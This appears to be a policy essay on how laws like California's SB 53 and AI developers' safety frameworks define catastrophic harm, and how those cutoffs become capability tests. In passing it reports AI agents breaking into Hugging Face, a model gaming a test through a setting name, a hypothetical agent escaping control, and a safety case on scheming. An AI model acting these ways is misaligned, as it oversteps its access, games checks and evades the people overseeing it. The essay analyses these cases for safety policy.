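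Marginal risk is a good reason to list some routes to harm and leave out others, but it can't determine a severity cutoff. A model that enables an amateur to make a nerve agent adds to the risk whether the attack would kill 20 people or 200. A very large harm might also involve no marginal risk, if the attacker could have caused it using publicly available information. The 29-page analysis contains no separate reason for the cutoffs of 50 people and $1 billion, or for the change from 100 people.

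The letters that the committee reproduced do not explain the numbers either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, were writing about the September 5 version, which included the new casualty figure. In the published excerpts, they objected to the revenue threshold, the penalties, the reporting deadline, the whistleblower rules and the risk to trade secrets, but not to the severity cutoff. Anthropic, an AI developer that supported the bill, described the risks the bill covered as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" and gave no numbers.

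### Where the figures probably came from

Legislators copied most of the figures in the table from other bills. The federal texts have the same unusual list of crimes as SB 53, down to theft by false pretense, and sponsors working independently would be unlikely to produce the same list. Wiener's July draft may have taken its figure of 100 people from a bill that New York's legislature had just passed. The Assembly committee noted that the two bills defined risks in similar ways and that SB 53 also drew on SB 1047.

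Copying doesn't explain why California's legislators chose a casualty threshold of 50 for SB 53. At the time, SB 1047 had no casualty number and New York's bill still used 100, so the change made SB 53 less like New York's bill, the most similar one in the country.

The two parts of the cutoff also don't appear to come from a common calculation. The July draft set $1 billion in damage as equivalent to about 100 casualties, or $10 million per person. Legislators later halved the number of people but kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied rate to $20 million. If they had derived both figures from one estimate of a catastrophe's severity, they would have had to change both or explain why only one was wrong. More likely, they chose two round numbers separately.

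Bargaining better explains the wording. Industry groups wanted a narrower bill, and by September they had one, with an equity exclusion and no audits. Safety advocates might have received the lower casualty figure in return. That concession would have added little to developers' obligations, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. When Wiener announced the July version, he summed up one difference from SB 1047 as "No liability", according to MultiState. A developer that already had to study whether its model could help someone release a pathogen would do much the same work whether the cutoff was 100 people or 50. The trade groups may not have cared enough about the number to bargain over it, which would also explain why they left it out of their letter. This is a guess, since neither the committee's analysis nor the letters it reproduces describe such a trade.

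The figure spread because of a wish for one national standard. New York's March 2026 amendment replaced the state's own cutoff with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a law firm's summary for clients, suggests that the closer match could make it easier for developers to comply in several states. The firm names three changes: which companies count as large, how high the penalties are and when enforcement begins. It doesn't list the casualty figure among them, although it notes elsewhere that the two states' definitions are the same. Illinois based a third state law on California's definition. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* described the three states' laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

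Federal sponsors have openly sought uniform rules. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's announcement of the FRONTIER Act (republished by Capitol Releases) promises a "uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road." If a federal law is going to replace three state laws that all use 50 people and $1 billion, keeping those figures avoids an argument. Raising them would look like weakening the states' protections, and lowering them would give industry something new to oppose.

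SB 53 may have given federal drafters another reason not to set the cutoff above 50 people. According to the Assembly committee, it lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law in place of the state's reporting rules, but only if the federal law is equivalent or stricter. A federal cutoff of 100 people might have failed that test. This matters less for the FRONTIER Act, which would override the state rules anyway.

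Most likely, California's legislators picked 50 for reasons they didn't write down, and everyone else found it convenient to agree. If California had kept 100, the others would probably have adopted 100 out of the same desire for uniformity. The agreement among five texts is therefore much weaker evidence for the figure than five independent judgments would be. And because nobody stated the figure's purpose, a developer or judge facing a borderline case has little to help them interpret it.

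### Who can revise the figures

Legislators expected the coverage rules in each of these bills to go out of date. SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, which MultiState thought would give that office "a ton of power" over AI companies. Legislators then replaced this power with the Department of Technology's annual recommendations, which don't have to cover the severity cutoff. To prepare them, the department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and it can suggest criteria based on what a model can do.

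The governor's working group urged legislators to make sure they could update numbers in the law and even "change the metrics altogether". That advice appears in a discussion of which developers to regulate, and nobody seems to have applied it to the severity cutoff.

Legislators could reasonably treat the computing threshold and the casualty threshold differently. The computing power needed to build a dangerous model can change within months as training methods improve, so it makes sense for experts to review that threshold often. Whether 50 casualties amount to a catastrophe is a moral and political question, and legislators may be right to make that judgment themselves.

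That argument works less well for the $1 billion. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill all lack an inflation adjustment for it, so its meaning changes without anyone making a judgment. If prices rose by 3% a year, the value of $1 billion after ten years, in today's money, would be:

$1 billion ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ $744 million.

After about 23 years, it would be worth roughly $500 million, the amount in SB 1047.

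Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a Commerce Department official would review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. Meanwhile, inflation would reduce the real value of the bill's $1 billion damage cutoff. If the official raised the thresholds faster than companies and models grew, the bill would require fewer developers to plan for catastrophes, while the cutoff for those catastrophes would be lower in real terms.

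## How AI developers define severe harm

Lawmakers ended up with the same two figures largely by copying one another, but AI developers still define severe harm in different ways. OpenAI has two definitions in force. In frameworks from 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, used figures close to California's, but only for some risks; Meta described the outcomes it wanted to prevent without giving amounts; and Google DeepMind wrote about "severe harm" without defining it.

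### OpenAI's definitions of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". This included existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but was not limited to it. "Many" was too vague to help staff much in applying the definition, since 100 deaths is a lot for a bus crash and very few for a pandemic. Given the size of the dollar figure, OpenAI probably had more than a few dozen deaths in mind.

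In April 2025, OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people" in its definition and left the dollar threshold unchanged. It also changed the meaning of "severe harm". In the 2023 version, the phrase described the harm to each victim, so a model that could do severe harm might threaten only one person. In the 2025 version, it refers to the whole disaster, and injuries must be "grave" to count toward it.

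"Thousands" is still loose. On the lowest literal reading, 2,000 people and $200 billion, OpenAI's cutoff is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for damage. If OpenAI meant 5,000 people and $500 billion, the multiples would be 100 and 500. Either way, $100 million in damage counts as much as one casualty, compared with $20 million in California. OpenAI's cutoff is therefore especially hard to reach for a disaster that costs a lot of money but hurts few people.

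OpenAI justifies its cutoff by saying that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. This explains why the cutoff is high but not why OpenAI chose this level, since the same reasoning would fit $50 billion or $1 trillion.

### One phrase with two meanings

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal compliance, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic had already split its policies in a similar way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy.

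OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. The framework's cutoff is "greater than 50 fatalities" from a single incident, while the law counts deaths and serious injuries together. An attack on a hospital network that seriously injured 60 patients and killed none would therefore meet the law's cutoff but not the framework's, if the framework is read literally.

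This is probably a slip rather than an attempt to narrow the law. OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including", so other harms can count, and it says elsewhere in the document that the framework covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. A regulator would presumably apply the statute's definition. The slip could still matter inside the company, because an analyst who built scenarios from the shorter wording might discard the hospital attack before anyone assessed it. For financial harm, OpenAI's paraphrase may be wider than the statute, because it refers to "property damages or losses", and "losses" could include the sales that shops lose in an outage.

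In both its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to evaluate "whether frontier capabilities create a risk of severe harm" through a holistic process. But "severe harm" refers to the higher cutoff in the Preparedness Framework and includes harms at the lower cutoff in the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI announces that a model poses little risk of severe harm, an outsider needs to know which definition it is using.

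Promises that appear only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are presumably harder for California to enforce. SB 53 allows penalties against a developer that breaks its own framework, and OpenAI has named a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as the one it publishes under that law.

### Risks between the two cutoffs

Suppose a model helped a small group make a nerve agent and release it in a crowded station, killing 400 people. That death toll would be eight times California's casualty threshold of 50, but only a fifth of 2,000, the lowest number OpenAI's threshold could mean.

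Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI would estimate the attack's severity and probability. If the risk remaining after safeguards were unacceptable, it would not deploy the model. If it accepted the risk, it would record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the station attack is too small to count as severe harm. OpenAI would still build safeguards against chemical weapons, because it treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category, and some attacks in that category could kill far more people. But it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent thousands of deaths. It is less convincing with a cutoff of 50, which a chemical attack could easily pass, and a model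 that was much better at chemistry than at biology might look safer than it was. Yet OpenAI repeats this priority and the reason for it in the Frontier Governance Framework, so the lower cutoff doesn't seem to have changed its approach.

OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework only to models that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU, which include a computing threshold. For models too small to meet those definitions, only the Preparedness Framework applies, and its cutoff is higher. A small model that was unusually good at manipulating people might fall outside both frameworks, since OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under the Preparedness Framework.

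In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can reduce harm, but they lack the framework's main feature, that a dangerous capability can delay a release.

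The 2023 version covered more of the smaller harms. OpenAI graded each capability from low to critical, and its "medium" level for persuasion applied to models that would significantly help "typical scams or spear phishers" (criminals who send fraudulent messages tailored to each victim). A medium score did not block a release, but it let OpenAI record a risk that was well below the severity cutoff. The two levels that remain are both tied to severe harm.

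The definition of severe harm also affects how OpenAI may respond to competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements, but it would first check that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Because severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, OpenAI could accept a higher risk of four-day blackouts and still pass this check. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which should limit how far it could relax its requirements.

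OpenAI has sometimes reacted strongly to harm far below either cutoff. A month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

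OpenAI attributed the added urgency to the break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that it was not simply reacting to the break-in. Still, it evidently treated a minor incident as a warning about more severe ones, which is a sensible way to handle a small harm wherever the severity cutoff is set.

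### OpenAI's planned revision

On the same day in August, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The changes OpenAI described mostly concern training. It wants to combine monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment, and to take better account of future models and the environments they run in. It did not mention changing how large a harm must be to count as severe.

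OpenAI has kept using its existing framework in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, uses it to designate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from mid-November, is still organized around the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. The April 2025 definition of severe harm therefore probably still applies.

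### Numbers, descriptions and adjectives

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerns a company's "risk tolerance", the maximum risk it will accept. The researchers think a company should express this as both a severity and a probability. The table shows the seven largest developers they covered.

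| Developer | Size of harm | Type of wording | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Numbers | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages | Numbers, for misuse only | 13% |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Descriptions | 22% |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" | Adjective | Below 10% |
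| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm" | Adjective | Below 10% |
| Microsoft | None that the raters singled out | None noted | Below 10% |
| Amazon | None that the raters singled out | None noted | Below 10% |

These wordings date from 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, released a third version of its policy in February 2026, replacing the one that Stelling and colleagues rated.

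xAI's figures look like those in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which also used 100 people and $1 billion, although xAI counted only deaths. The company applied them to weapons of mass destruction and "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure", and it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. For cyberattacks, this is close to the reverse of California's definition. If terrorists used a model to cause the $2 billion blackout and directed every step, the attack would exceed xAI's figure but would not count under SB 53. If an agent escaped its developer's control and caused the blackout by itself, it would count under SB 53, but xAI had no figure for it. A company could therefore adopt a number very close to the statute's and still be measuring different events.

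Meta listed "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each area of risk, with accompanying threat scenarios but no numeric cutoffs. One outcome is an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, regardless of the loss. Another is widespread economic damage through "scaled long-form fraud and scams". The 50,000 scams that took $25,000 each would fit that description well, though SB 53 probably excludes them because they are separate incidents.

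Meta's list is narrower than it looks because the commitment to stop development applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. A model that made fraud much cheaper might not qualify if criminals could already run the same fraud with other tools. "Widespread" is also vague, so two analysts could agree that the scams would cost $1.25 billion and still disagree about whether the damage was widespread.

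Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words, the highest score on that criterion, and gave xAI 50%. The criterion asks whether a company has described a tolerance for every risk it covers, and a scenario is enough. Meta's outcomes therefore meet it better than a precise number that covers only misuse. It would still be easier to tell whether a particular blackout exceeded xAI's tolerance than Meta's.

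A good framework can also lack a clear severity definition. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, mainly for how it governs and reduces risk. One of its safeguard standards was that attackers should be very unlikely to get consistent help that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm". Amazon had the highest score for security measures, 74%, which it described over nearly three pages, naming specific encryption standards. Both companies scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance, and Amazon did not specify how large a disaster it was trying to prevent.

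None of the 12 companies stated a risk tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm scored 10% on that criterion because the raters could not tell how likely such a harm would have to be for OpenAI to consider the risk unacceptable. A severity figure alone doesn't identify which models are too dangerous to release, because almost any powerful model has some tiny chance of contributing to thousands of deaths.

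The scores involve a lot of judgment and cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company with a careful internal definition of severe harm would score badly with SaferAI if it didn't publish that definition. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts other evidence of safety work, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

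### The review that had to supply its own definition

Google DeepMind's framework tied its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened" or "severe". The company declined to set acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, because it considered its capability levels for those risks exploratory.

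A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's researchers wrote one arguing that a model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no definition of severe harm in it, only examples, such as persuasion and cyberattacks, and some indirect routes, such as a model sabotaging code or research. By comparison, they would expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes and a car maker's to use a scale of injuries.

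Without a definition of severe harm, it is unclear what the safety case has to prove. Evidence that a model cannot cause $200 billion in damage may fall far short of showing that it cannot cause $1 billion. DeepMind and a reviewer could agree about everything the model did in testing and still disagree about whether the safety case succeeded, because they were considering different levels of harm.

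The reviewers therefore wrote their own definition: more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale, but used 100 deaths instead of the Act's 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Act's figures come from California, where legislators left no recorded explanation for them.

The reviewers' definition classifies some of the earlier examples differently from California's. The hospital attack with 60 serious injuries would not be severe, because nobody died and the casualties were far short of thousands. The three-day payment outage that cost $3 billion in lost business would be severe, because "economic impact" includes lost sales. The nerve agent attack that killed 400 people would be severe under both definitions but not under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

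In an April 2025 paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the exact threshold unspecified. They excluded any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, and included existential risks. For harms in between, they wrote that severity "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", because it depends on society's tolerance for risk.

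DeepMind could state which harms its safety case covers and still leave society to decide how many deaths are acceptable. It is reasonable to be wary of a company making that decision for everyone else. Stating that a safety case covers incidents that kill more than 100 people would describe the document's scope without implying that 99 deaths are tolerable. California's legislature has since given one society's answer, at least for deciding what developers must disclose.

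Excluding regular harms is also a problem because it sorts harms by frequency instead of size, so a disaster could stop being severe by becoming common. One regional blackout caused by AI agents might qualify as a severe harm, but if the agents caused one every month, the researchers' definition would seem to exclude them all, even though each did the same damage. The researchers probably meant harms that were already routine before AI, which would be a more defensible rule. Even that rule would tend to exclude fraud, however much larger the losses became, since people were losing money to scams long before AI.

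If severity is a question for society, companies could at least ask outsiders where to set the cutoff. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a documented process for setting a risk tolerance, and almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on that tolerance. DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned using relevant research and information shared through industry forums to set its capability levels.

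## How a severity cutoff becomes a test of a model

A severity cutoff may be set in deaths or dollars, but no test of an AI model counts either. A developer can ask a model 300 questions about virology or have it attack a simulated company network, but can't release a pathogen to see how many people die. To turn a severity cutoff into a test, the developer has to imagine a way the harm could happen, work out which ability the model would need, find a task that measures that ability, and choose the score at which to act.

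### From thousands of casualties to a score of 31%

OpenAI has published enough about its biological tests to trace each step from a severity cutoff to a test of a model. The table draws on its Preparedness Framework and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of a model OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Step | OpenAI's choice | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
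| Severity cutoff | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | The company's judgment |
| Scenario | Terrorists without a state's backing use a known biological threat | A threat model that an internal safety group approves |
| Ability | Giving meaningful help to people with basic technical training | The scenario |
| Test | 322 questions about failed virology experiments | A hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skill is a main bottleneck |
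| Score | 31% | Roughly what the top fifth of 36 virologists achieved |

Each step could have gone differently. OpenAI's scenario has no death toll, only a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks, so someone has to judge whether those attacks could kill thousands. If the main obstacle is obtaining materials, a high score on laboratory questions is weaker evidence of danger than OpenAI assumes.

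The 31% passing score comes from a study in which the virologists averaged 22.1%. Their 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up and used as an estimate of the 80th. Astra scored about 56%. The severity cutoff helps determine whether OpenAI tests for biology at all, but it doesn't affect the passing score, because a good virologist would score the same whether the cutoff were 50 deaths or a million.

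OpenAI also has to decide how to count refusals. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% OpenAI chose as its warning level. But Astra had refused many questions, and counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

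The tests for the Critical level are further from any real attack. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI uses this task as a stand-in for skills that could help someone design a biological threat, though the protein itself is not one. It set the warning level at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI admits that setting a level for this task "is difficult", and it has not published an estimate of how much more dangerous a model at 0.60 would be than one at 0.40.

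Tests also go wrong for ordinary reasons. In an older protein test, OpenAI didn't tell the model how many of the five options were correct. Some versions of the model worked out the number from a setting whose name included the words "single_true". OpenAI is now retiring the test.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, considers the scores alongside other evidence, such as trials by outside experts, and advises the company's leadership, who make the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI used to say it would not release any model above "medium" risk but will now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards. The test therefore mostly determines how strong the safeguards must be, and people still have to judge whether they are strong enough.

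### Which abilities get a test

OpenAI tests most closely for what it calls Tracked Categories. An ability belongs in one if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario leads to severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
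- **Net new:** nobody could already cause the outcome at that scale, with those resources or at that cost, using tools from around 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself.

Severity alone isn't enough for OpenAI to track a risk. It expects nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity", apparently than radiological ones, but it stopped tracking both in 2025. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the nuclear risk. It moved both risks to its Research Categories, which cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five of its criteria for tracking.

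OpenAI could have done the same with persuasion if measurement had been the only problem. Instead, it left persuasion off both lists and cited its definition of severe harm, which suggests that the severity cutoff played a part in the decision. Thezvi reports that output from OpenAI's own o3 model called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. A chatbot's output is weak evidence, but a research category would have been the natural place for a risk that OpenAI didn't know how to test.

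Persuasion could plausibly kill thousands of people, for example if someone used a model during an epidemic to talk a large part of the population out of getting vaccinated. But the deaths would come over many months and through many people's decisions, and it would be hard to say which deaths the model had caused. Persuasion might therefore meet the severity criterion more easily than the first and last criteria.

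Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets tiers of ability for every risk it covers except manipulation, so no test result on manipulation would move a model into a higher tier and trigger stronger safeguards.

Fraud has never had its own tracked category. It might meet the severity criterion if OpenAI added up a year's losses, since the company's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. One of its research categories, on models that can survive and copy themselves, covers crimes that "collectively" cause severe harm. Fraud is less likely to meet the other criteria, so lowering the dollar cutoff might not be enough to get it tracked. Criminals already run scams on a huge scale, so OpenAI could say that the outcome is not new, although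 a scam that once needed a call center and now needs one laptop might count as new because it costs less to run. The losses also build up gradually, which gives banks and police time to respond.

### Outcomes and abilities

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ more in the kind of risk than in the size of the harm. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI mentions a death toll for only one of the six levels across its three tracked categories. It says a novel biological threat at the Critical level could cause "millions of deaths".

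A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this an outcome-based threshold and OpenAI's a capability-based one. It points out that a model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold, even though the two describe roughly the same danger. A model that can break into well-defended networks by itself meets OpenAI's level, but DeepMind would also have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed because of the model and how much they would cost.

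DeepMind's wording is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to check. It is also ambiguous, because "at severe scale" could describe either the possible disaster or the expected harm. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster is an expected harm of $500 million. DeepMind also hasn't defined "severe".

Capability wording can be vague too. OpenAI's High level requires a model that "automates" hacking, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. Anthropic has had similar trouble with the wording of its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, it said that "many models already" give significant help if the threshold is read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording.

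A company's policy can also lack a threshold for a type of harm. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. In tests of a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may have taken other precautions, but no published rule required them.

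### Expected harm as a common unit

To compare such different thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they use this formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 break-ins of one type each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so the model has added $20 million. The researchers calculate this difference for each type of attack and add up the results.

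The starting point is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, roughly 30 times the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. They scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and also used figures on cybersecurity spending. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes the cost of defenses, which probably wouldn't count as property damage under SB 53.

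Anterola and colleagues then ask how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. The answer depends on who can use it. They give ordinary public access an exposure of 1. Access for vetted customers gets a lower number, and releasing the model's weights can get a higher one, because anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. They find that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Working backward gives the harm from unrestricted public access:

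$1 billion ÷ 0.015 ≈ $67 billion a year.

The researchers' own figure, before rounding, is $67.9 billion. If the limit were $500 million, exposure would have to fall to about 0.74%.

The 1.5% is not a share of customers. A company could admit half its applicants and stay below 1.5% if it rejected nearly all the criminals, or admit one applicant in 100 and exceed it if one of those admitted was a ransomware gang using a stolen identity. An auditor would therefore need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users bypass the model's restrictions, and how well the company protects the weights. The researchers offer 1.5% as a target for such audits and don't claim that any existing system meets it.

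They also acknowledge that the calculation is uncertain. Apart from the $500 billion, most of the important inputs are their own assumptions, including all the exposure numbers. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack in a way that made the parts add up, so the division isn't independent evidence of where the harm comes from. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the model's added harm becomes about $14 billion and the exposure target about 7%. If it costs $1 trillion, they become about $136 billion and 0.7%. The only result they defend across this range is that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm a year.

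The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud against businesses and off-the-shelf malware. The researchers believe that defensive AI is most mature in these areas. If it prevented three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more capable attackers.

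A more basic problem is that the researchers compare a yearly total with SB 53's $1 billion cutoff, which applies to a single incident. They acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference for scale, since most of their total comes from small crimes far below the cutoff. A million thefts of $60,000 each would exceed the reference 60 times over, though none would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. Conversely, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds only $100 million to expected harm, a tenth of the reference, although the attack itself would be 100 times SB 53's cutoff.

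If developers used this method to decide on releases, the choice of cutoff would greatly affect the safeguards they needed. The model's added harm of $67.9 billion is about a third of $200 billion, the lowest amount that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" could mean. Even if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, the added harm would stay below $200 billion. A developer that treated $200 billion as its yearly limit could give everyone access without further safeguards, while one that used $1 billion would have to cut the added harm by more than 98%. Neither OpenAI nor California uses its figure this way.

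Anterola and colleagues don't use the dollar figures to set their own proposed test either. They suggest that every company strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at a rate clearly above zero. They chose this level because no model had managed it before 2026, and they say its justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation". That is sensible when the dollar figure could be several times too high or too low, but it means the passing score is again not based on the size of the harm.

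Even for a test this simple, companies would have to agree in advance on the number of attempts, because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They would also have to agree on how much text the model can process during an attempt, because a model that always fails with a small limit may succeed with a larger one.

### Why there is no biological figure

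Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks, with harm measured in casualties instead of dollars, but they don't put numbers into it because they found the evidence "too thin" to support a figure. Cybercrime is so common that researchers can survey its victims, but biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record for estimating how many people will attempt one or how many casualties each successful attack would cause.

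The chance of success is also hard to estimate. An attacker has to get through several stages, some of which mostly require information and others physical work and practical skill. Existing tests concentrate on the informational stages. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with some of the later stages, which have the greatest potential consequences.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of solving the information problems and then a 1% chance of completing the physical work. The overall chance of success is 0.2%. If a model raises the first chance to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. That is still low, but if a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths per attempt rise from 200 to 800. How alarming that is depends on the chance of completing the physical work and the number of people a successful attack would kill, and a test of the model's knowledge doesn't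 measure either one.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also make an attack look less likely than it is. If there are several ways to complete a stage, an attacker who fails at one can try another, so an estimate based on a single route is too low.

For AI self-improvement, the researchers propose looking for models that speed up AI progress beyond its previous trend, instead of estimating expected harm. Faster AI research could worsen many different risks, so there is no single scenario in which to count casualties.

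### One ability, very different harms

Better data would improve these estimates, but a developer would still struggle to connect a test score to a severity cutoff, because the same ability can cause harms of very different sizes. Suppose a model can break into a company's network and shut it down. A criminal who used it against a furniture maker might cause $10 million in damage, while an attack on a company whose software thousands of hospitals and warehouses depend on might cause $10 billion. The model could do much the same work in both attacks and get the same score in a simulation. The difference in damage comes from the target, the quality of the backups and the speed of the repairs.

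Harder tests give some information about the scale of harm a model could cause, because the most valuable targets often have better defenses. A model that can defeat only weak networks is less likely to cause a $10 billion disaster. This is presumably why OpenAI's cyber levels refer to "hardened" targets. But test difficulty is only a rough guide to scale, since a poorly defended supplier can be more important than a well-defended bank.

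Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyberattacks. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating in terms of what Astra can do, such as finding unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

The evidence for the rating also concerns ability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. It therefore built a test from newer flaws, and experts separately tried the model on well-protected software. These results don't show whether an attack using Astra would cause $10 million, $10 billion or $200 billion in damage. OpenAI could apply the rating without knowing this, because the ability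 alone requires its strictest safeguards.

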